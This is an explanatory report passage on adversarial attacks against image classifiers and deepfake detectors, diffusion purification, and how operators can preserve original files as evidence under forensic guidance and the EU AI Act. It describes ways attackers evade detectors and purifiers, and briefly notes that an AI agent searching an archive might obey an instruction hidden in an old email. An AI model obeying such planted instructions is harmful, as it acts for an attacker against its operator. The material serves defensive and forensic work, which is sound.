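Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, returned to MagNet's idea of watching how a classifier's answer changes. They wanted to recognise fake faces that an attacker had altered to fool fake-image detectors. Their purifier was a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The alarm measures

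|f(T(x)) − f(x)|

where T is the filter and f is the detector's raw score before conversion to a probability. Attacks depend on exact pixel patterns, so filtering should change the score of an attacked picture more than that of a normal one.

The result depended heavily on the detector. With EFFORT, the alarm had an AUC of 0.98 on attacks the researchers had made for a competition, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on three other groups of attacked pictures. The alarm mostly did much worse with five other detectors built on the same network, and the researchers could not explain why.

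JPEG compression weakened even the best version. At quality 80, EFFORT's AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79. At quality 70 and below, no combination of filters tested gave a usable signal. In an earlier trial that combined two other detectors, the alarm could hardly distinguish attacked pictures from compressed real ones, with an AUC of 0.53.

The false-alarm rates come from a different alarm in the same study. This alarm cropped each picture and recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed. It had an AUC of 0.98 in the first test. The researchers then applied it to the competition's test pictures and estimated how heavily each one had been compressed.

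| Estimated JPEG quality | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 90 or higher | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 10.5% |
| 70 to 79 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 87.2% |

Recompressing a real photograph changed the eight detectors' outputs in almost the same way as an attack. An operator who relied on this alarm would treat most heavily compressed photographs as hostile. Kim and colleagues attribute both failures to JPEG compression, which disturbs the same fine detail that attacks use. The normal examples used to set the alarm's threshold therefore need to include compressed photographs.

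### What a trace cannot bring back

A suitable detector can often show that someone regenerated a picture, but not what the regeneration removed. RemTraceNet, for example, cannot recover a damaged message or identify the watermark's owner.

After purification removes a PRC watermark, the pixels may not even show that the picture ever had one. Goonatilake and Ateniese reason that if a test could tell which of a remover's outputs had carried the watermark, anyone could detect the watermark in an unprocessed picture without the secret key, by running the remover on the picture and then applying the test. PRC is designed to make such detection impossible for any efficient program. If 30% of an archive's pictures had a PRC watermark before purification, the archivist's best estimate of the chance that a purified picture had one is therefore still 30%, unless its subject or source provides other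 evidence.

This argument assumes that PRC is as secure as intended. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite recent work that breaks a practical version with about four million operations, so a remnant of a real watermark might sometimes be recognisable. Older watermarks have no such guarantee of secrecy, and a faint remnant of one could survive even when nobody can read the message.

The same limit applies to real details. If a detector finds that a scan has passed through a purifier, a doctor has good reason to distrust it, but still needs the original scan to see the outline of a lesion that the purifier erased.

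## Using a purifier without destroying evidence

If an operator stores the unpurified file and purifies a copy, an archivist won't have to search the picture for traces of purification. Forensic examiners already work this way, because they often need to process a picture to see something in it, and a court may later ask what it looked like before processing.

### What an investigator has to establish

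Suppose a classifier makes a harmful mistake on a purified picture. An investigator will want to know:

- What file arrived, and when?
- What did the system change in it, and which model and settings made the change?
- Did anyone try to attack the system, whether or not the attack worked?
- Would the system reach the same decision if someone reran it?

Guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that advises forensic laboratories, covers much of this. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* (version 1.0) allow examiners to process an image if they preserve the original and work on a copy, document the steps well enough for someone with similar training to follow them, and present the result as processed. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) sets nearly the same conditions and also tells examiners to avoid adding misleading artifacts or losing detail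 in a way that could lead to a wrong interpretation.

A generative purifier is hard to reconcile with that last rule. SWGDE warns that even simple noise filters can remove relevant detail if examiners overuse them, and a purifier also adds new detail from its prior. A purified picture can still be a reasonable input for a classifier, but an examiner shouldn't interpret it as though it were the evidence.

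SWGDE's draft *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Imagery* (version 1.1, 2024) includes a worked example that applies easily to purifiers. An agency receives a video by email, and its server logs the date, time, file name and hash. A technician downloads a working copy, checks that the hash matches, makes thirteen enhanced stills, uploads them with their own hashes, and signs the log. SWGDE calls such processed images derivative evidence and wants them protected as carefully as the original.

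An automatic purifier has no technician who could testify about what happened, so its log has to be complete enough for an outside expert to explain. SWGDE distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the file since it arrived, from authentication, meaning that the picture is what it is claimed to be. A matching hash shows only integrity, so the hash of a photograph that the sender forged will still match if the operator has kept the file intact.

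### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, but it does not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A purifier at a news agency will probably fall outside both groups.

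Even a high-risk system may not have to keep its original inputs. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. But Article 12 requires logs for remote biometric identification to include the input data for any search that led to a match.

The AI Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on the basis of which it produces an output. If the purifier is part of the system, the input data seems to be the original picture. An operator who treats the purifier as separate preprocessing could argue that it is the purified one. The minimum logging requirement also leaves out searches without a match, so it would not cover a wanted person whose face the purifier had altered too much to recognise.

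Two draft standards add some detail. Neither was final in June, when Smith (2026) described their progress in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft on logging, lists potential attacks and unusual inputs among the triggers for a log entry, and a log can include the input itself.

CEN's draft European *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An operator who stores only purified pictures could arguably meet that definition, because the logs might show that the purifier and the classifier worked as designed even though nobody could establish what picture the system had received.

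### The order of operations

A pipeline that keeps the evidence could work as follows:

1. Hash the file exactly as it arrived and store it, before any software resizes, converts or recompresses it.
2. Check the original for a provenance record and for watermarks.
3. Run forensic and anomaly detectors on the original and save their scores.
4. Purify a copy and send it only to the classifier that needs protection.
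5. Log the versions of the purifier and classifier, the noise level, the random seed, the purified copy's hash, a summary of the residual and the classifier's answer.
6. Label the purified copy as regenerated and link it to the original, for example with a new C2PA record.

If speed matters, the second, third and fourth steps can run at the same time, as long as every program reads the stored original. The table shows what an operator loses by changing the order.

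| Mistake | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Resizing or converting the file before hashing it | Proof of which file arrived, the signed record's hash check, and some compression traces |
| Hashing only the purified picture | Any proof of what arrived, although the hash will always match |
| Purifying before looking for watermarks | Many watermarks, so "no watermark found" means little |
| Purifying before running forensic detectors | Most evidence of tampering |
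| Purifying before looking for defects | Many faults |
| Filling in the log later from the current settings | The seed, and the real settings if someone has since updated the purifier |
| Labelling pictures only when they leave the company | The warning for staff who take them from internal storage, perhaps to train a model |

The seed lets an investigator reproduce the noise the purifier added. It has to be unpredictable, because purifiers protect poorly against attackers who know the random numbers in advance. Deriving the seed from the file's hash would make replays convenient, but an attacker who knew the rule could test altered pictures privately and submit only one whose attack survives purification.

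Rerunning the purifier with the same seed may still not reproduce every pixel on different hardware, since small rounding differences can grow over a hundred steps. Storing the purified copy lets an investigator rerun the classifier on exactly the picture it received.

An operator who keeps both the original and purified pictures doesn't need to store the full residual, because subtracting one from the other reproduces it. A short summary, such as the total change and the location of the most altered patch, makes the log easier to search.

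The purified picture and the residual can't replace the original file. Adding them together restores the original pixels if the operator stored both without loss, but deleting the original still loses its metadata and signed record, and its hash can no longer be checked. Many purifiers also shrink the picture first, and the residual then leaves out whatever the shrinking removed.

### One incident, two designs

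Suppose a freelance photographer sends the news agency a picture of two ambulances outside a bombed clinic. The agency runs pictures through a purifier and then through a classifier, which it uses to decide which ones an editor must check. The classifier marks this picture as routine, and the agency publishes it.

Eight months later, a rival agency complains that the photograph is its own, that it had a watermark, and that only one ambulance was there. The number on that ambulance's door has also changed from 41 to 47. The rival suspects that the freelancer altered the picture to get it past the editor.

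In the first design, the purifier runs as soon as a file arrives, and the agency stores only the purified picture. In the second, the agency follows the six steps above. Both designs log the original's hash, the model versions, the settings, the seed and the classifier's answer, to keep the comparison fair.

| Question | Only the purified picture stored | Both pictures stored |
|---|---|---|
| Which file arrived? | Only if someone else produces it and its hash matches | Yes |
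| Did it have a provenance record? | No | Yes |
| Did it carry the rival's watermark? | Only if the watermark survives purification | Yes, if it was still readable on arrival |
| Was the second ambulance already there on arrival? | Almost certainly, since a purifier rarely adds one | Yes |
| Who changed the door number, the sender or the purifier? | No | Yes, if the rival's picture is genuine |
| Did the sender attack the classifier? | Not reliably | Often |
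| Does the classifier give the logged answer again? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the purifier produce the same copy again? | No | Yes, or nearly |
| How likely was this answer? | No | Yes, by purifying the original many times |
| Who made the forgery? | No | Not from the picture alone, though it may contain leads |

An agency with the first design would find it hard to establish what changed the door number, because its own purifier might have done it. Learned compressors have changed digits while leaving them perfectly readable, so the freelance could plausibly blame the purifier.

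With the second design, an investigator can also use the rival's photograph to look for an attack, by subtracting it from the file that arrived and examining the difference outside the forged area. Some of that difference may come from ordinary recompression. To check, the investigator can add the leftover pattern to the rival's photograph, then repeat the test with random patterns of the same size. If only the leftover pattern changes the classifier's answer, an attack is the likely explanation.

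The same subtraction works badly on a purified picture. Measurements by Evennou and Kijak imply that DiffPure itself changes a 256 by 256 picture by about 14 in ℓ2 norm, twice the size of the largest attack in the ImageNet tests. Purification might also have removed much of the attack.

Purifying the original repeatedly with new seeds can also suggest how much the attacker knew. If the answer is "routine" in 95 of 100 runs, the attacker may have designed the attack with the purifier in mind. If the answer is "routine" in only 3, the attacker may have been lucky or may have submitted many versions. The agency can search its log for similar pictures to find out which.

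### Costs and objections

A service that receives a million pictures a day, averaging 2 megabytes each, would need about 365 terabytes to keep every original for six months. Purifying those pictures with DiffPure, at the 4.13 seconds per picture that Nguyen and colleagues measured, would require about 48 high-end processors running all day. An operator with the budget for those processors can probably pay for the storage too.

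The operator could also keep every picture for 30 days, and after that only the ones a detector flagged and a random sample. This would cut storage to roughly a sixth if the pictures kept longer made up 1% of the total. But it would probably have deleted the ambulance photograph, which nobody questioned for eight months.

Legal minimums may be too short for such cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the AI Act's rule that providers of high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. CEN's draft calls for keeping logs longer when a possible harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

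Privacy is a more serious objection, because original files can contain faces, home locations and other personal data. Purification removes the location if the software drops the metadata, but it usually leaves the face recognisable, so storing only purified pictures protects people less than it may seem. The operator can encrypt the originals, restrict who may open them and delete them on a fixed date. Keeping the hash after deletion takes almost no space and lets someone who still has a copy of the file prove that it arrived. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime in many countries, so the operator needs a separate, lawful procedure for reporting them and handing them over.

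Stored originals may also be dangerous. A document can contain malware, and an AI agent searching the archive might obey an instruction hidden in an old email, although an adversarial picture does nothing until a model processes it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to quarantine imported data that fails security checks. An operator can do the same with originals by keeping them away from ordinary software, search tools and training data.

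The programs that read raw files can also be attacked. The security company Everfox points out that a flaw in a file checker could let an attacker take control of it. Everfox's own product extracts a description of an incoming PDF, immediately discards the original and builds a new file from the description. This resembles the first design in the ambulance incident. It may stop the malware, but it leaves an investigator no sample unless another system kept one. A safer way to keep the evidence is to run each checker in isolation, without network access, and let it return only a few scores in a fixed format. An attacker who took over the checker could then falsify a score but not reach the rest of the network.

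Attackers can also fool detectors that read unpurified pictures. Jiang and colleagues attacked three reconstruction-based detectors of generated images. Attacks made with full knowledge of the detectors cut accuracy to almost zero. Attacks built for a different detector, trained on a different generator's images, still cut average accuracy to between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

Purifying the input first would not have helped much, since these detectors also did badly on purified pictures. It is better to treat their scores as evidence than to trust a picture because of a clean result alone. Keeping the original also makes the attacker's task harder over time, because an investigator can test it with detectors developed after the attacker made it.

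*Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang et al., 2025) showed that a purifier can be tampered with and still behave normally on clean inputs. An operator who has stored the original inputs can use them to check the purifier against a trusted version.

### A proposed test of signal survival

Developers could report a purifier's *signal survival* alongside its clean and robust accuracy. Signal survival is the share of a known signal that a detector can still use after purification. The test below is only a proposal.

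The tester collects pictures with known watermarks, real defects, forged areas and small pieces of text, along with similar pictures that have none of these. The purifier processes all of them at every noise level the developer recommends, several times each with different seeds. For each signal, a named detector with a fixed threshold examines the pictures before and after. Survival is then

S = (D₁ − F₁) / (D₀ − F₀)

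where D is the share of pictures with the signal that the detector flags, and F is the share of pictures without it that the detector flags. The subscript 0 means before purification and 1 means after. A value of 1 means that the detector separates the two groups as well as before, and 0 means that it can no longer separate them at all.

Subtracting false alarms makes a large difference to the survival figure. In tests by Cannas and colleagues, strong JPEG AI compression raised the share of generated pictures that detectors flagged from 72% to 86%, but it also raised the share of real photographs flagged from 11% to 72%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 61 percentage points to 14, so survival is 14/61, or 0.23. The detectors lost more than three-quarters of their ability to tell generated pictures from real ones.

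For scores without a fixed threshold, a report can use AUC instead, measured from the 50% that guessing would achieve. As an example, the survival figures below are calculated from the defect tests by Cao and colleagues, using their averages for DiffPure and CFA over 15 kinds of product.

| Purification steps | Defect signal that survives | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 22.7% |
| 25 | 80% | 42.4% |
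| 50 | 72% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 58% | 53.2% |
| 200 | 37% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 26% | 49.6% |

A buyer could see immediately that this purifier is unsuitable for defect inspection. Its best result under attack is barely better than guessing, and by that point it has removed 42% of the defect signal. The report should give the worst result for any one product as well as the average.

The test needs many pictures. If 300 cracks all survive, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Invented defects are even easier to miss. In the earlier calculation with rare flecks, the purifier added a fleck to only 0.076% of clean pictures, so a test with 1,000 clean pictures would have a 47% chance of finding no added flecks.

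Similar tests exist for single kinds of signal. *Editing Away the Evidence* proposes a stress test that embeds random messages in pictures, edits each picture at several strengths, and measures how much of the message a decoder recovers. The procedure is useful, although the paper's results are hypothetical. The paper also describes W-Bench, a benchmark from the developers of VINE for testing watermarks under advanced editing. The experiment by Cao and colleagues is closer to the proposal in one respect, because it measures both the surviving signal and the resistance to attack at the same noise levels.

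A developer could cheat by training a purifier to preserve the particular watermarks in the test. An independent tester could make this harder by keeping some of the signals secret and changing them regularly. No such test can measure whether a signal survives if nobody thought to include it, so a good result would not justify deleting the originals.

### When to flag or reject the input instead

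Purifying every input is hard to justify when attacks are rare. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Wesego and Rooshenas, DiffPure caused about 340 extra mistakes per 10,000 clean pictures. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is an attack that would fool an unprotected classifier, and the purifier stops about 43% of such attacks, as in Du and colleagues' test. Purification then reduces total harm only if a successful attack does at least 800 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, roughly. If the two are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about 7% of the inputs. Neither estimate includes the harm from losing evidence.

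An operator can instead run the classifier on both versions and ask a person to check any picture on which the answers differ. With the same accuracy figures, the answers would differ for at least 340 of every 10,000 ordinary pictures. Checking them would be a heavy workload for a large website but might be manageable for a hospital or a factory. This method would still miss attacks that fool the classifier on both versions.

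The better choice depends on how much detail the decision needs and whether anyone has time to look.

| Task | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting uploaded photographs by subject | Purify a copy | A broad label needs little fine detail |
| Choosing products on web pages with an AI agent | Purify a copy and save the page | The agent has to act quickly, and the page may change |
| Inspecting welds or castings | Use a detector such as AdvRAD, or flag | Purifying first can hide the fault |
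| Reading a medical scan | Flag, and repeat the scan if necessary | An altered lesion can look like healthy tissue |
| Paying a supplier's invoice | Flag, and telephone the supplier | Rewriting can keep the fraud and remove the clues |
| Examining a photograph for a court | Examine the original | The traces that a purifier removes may be the evidence |

AdvRAD is an exception to the usual advice about noise because it finds faults by removing them. So Cao and colleagues recommend adding enough noise to overwhelm both the attack and the fault, but not so much that the product's main features are lost.

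Rejecting an input can destroy evidence too. The GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires government agencies to block, quarantine or drop any data a filter flags as suspicious, until a trusted source other than the sender has reviewed and approved it. Dropping a file protects the network about as well as quarantining it, but leaves an investigator nothing to examine.

Attackers also learn from each rejection that a version failed. Honest senders may have files rejected too if heavy compression triggers the alarm. The operator can reduce both problems by keeping each rejected file and always replying with the same neutral request for a better copy.
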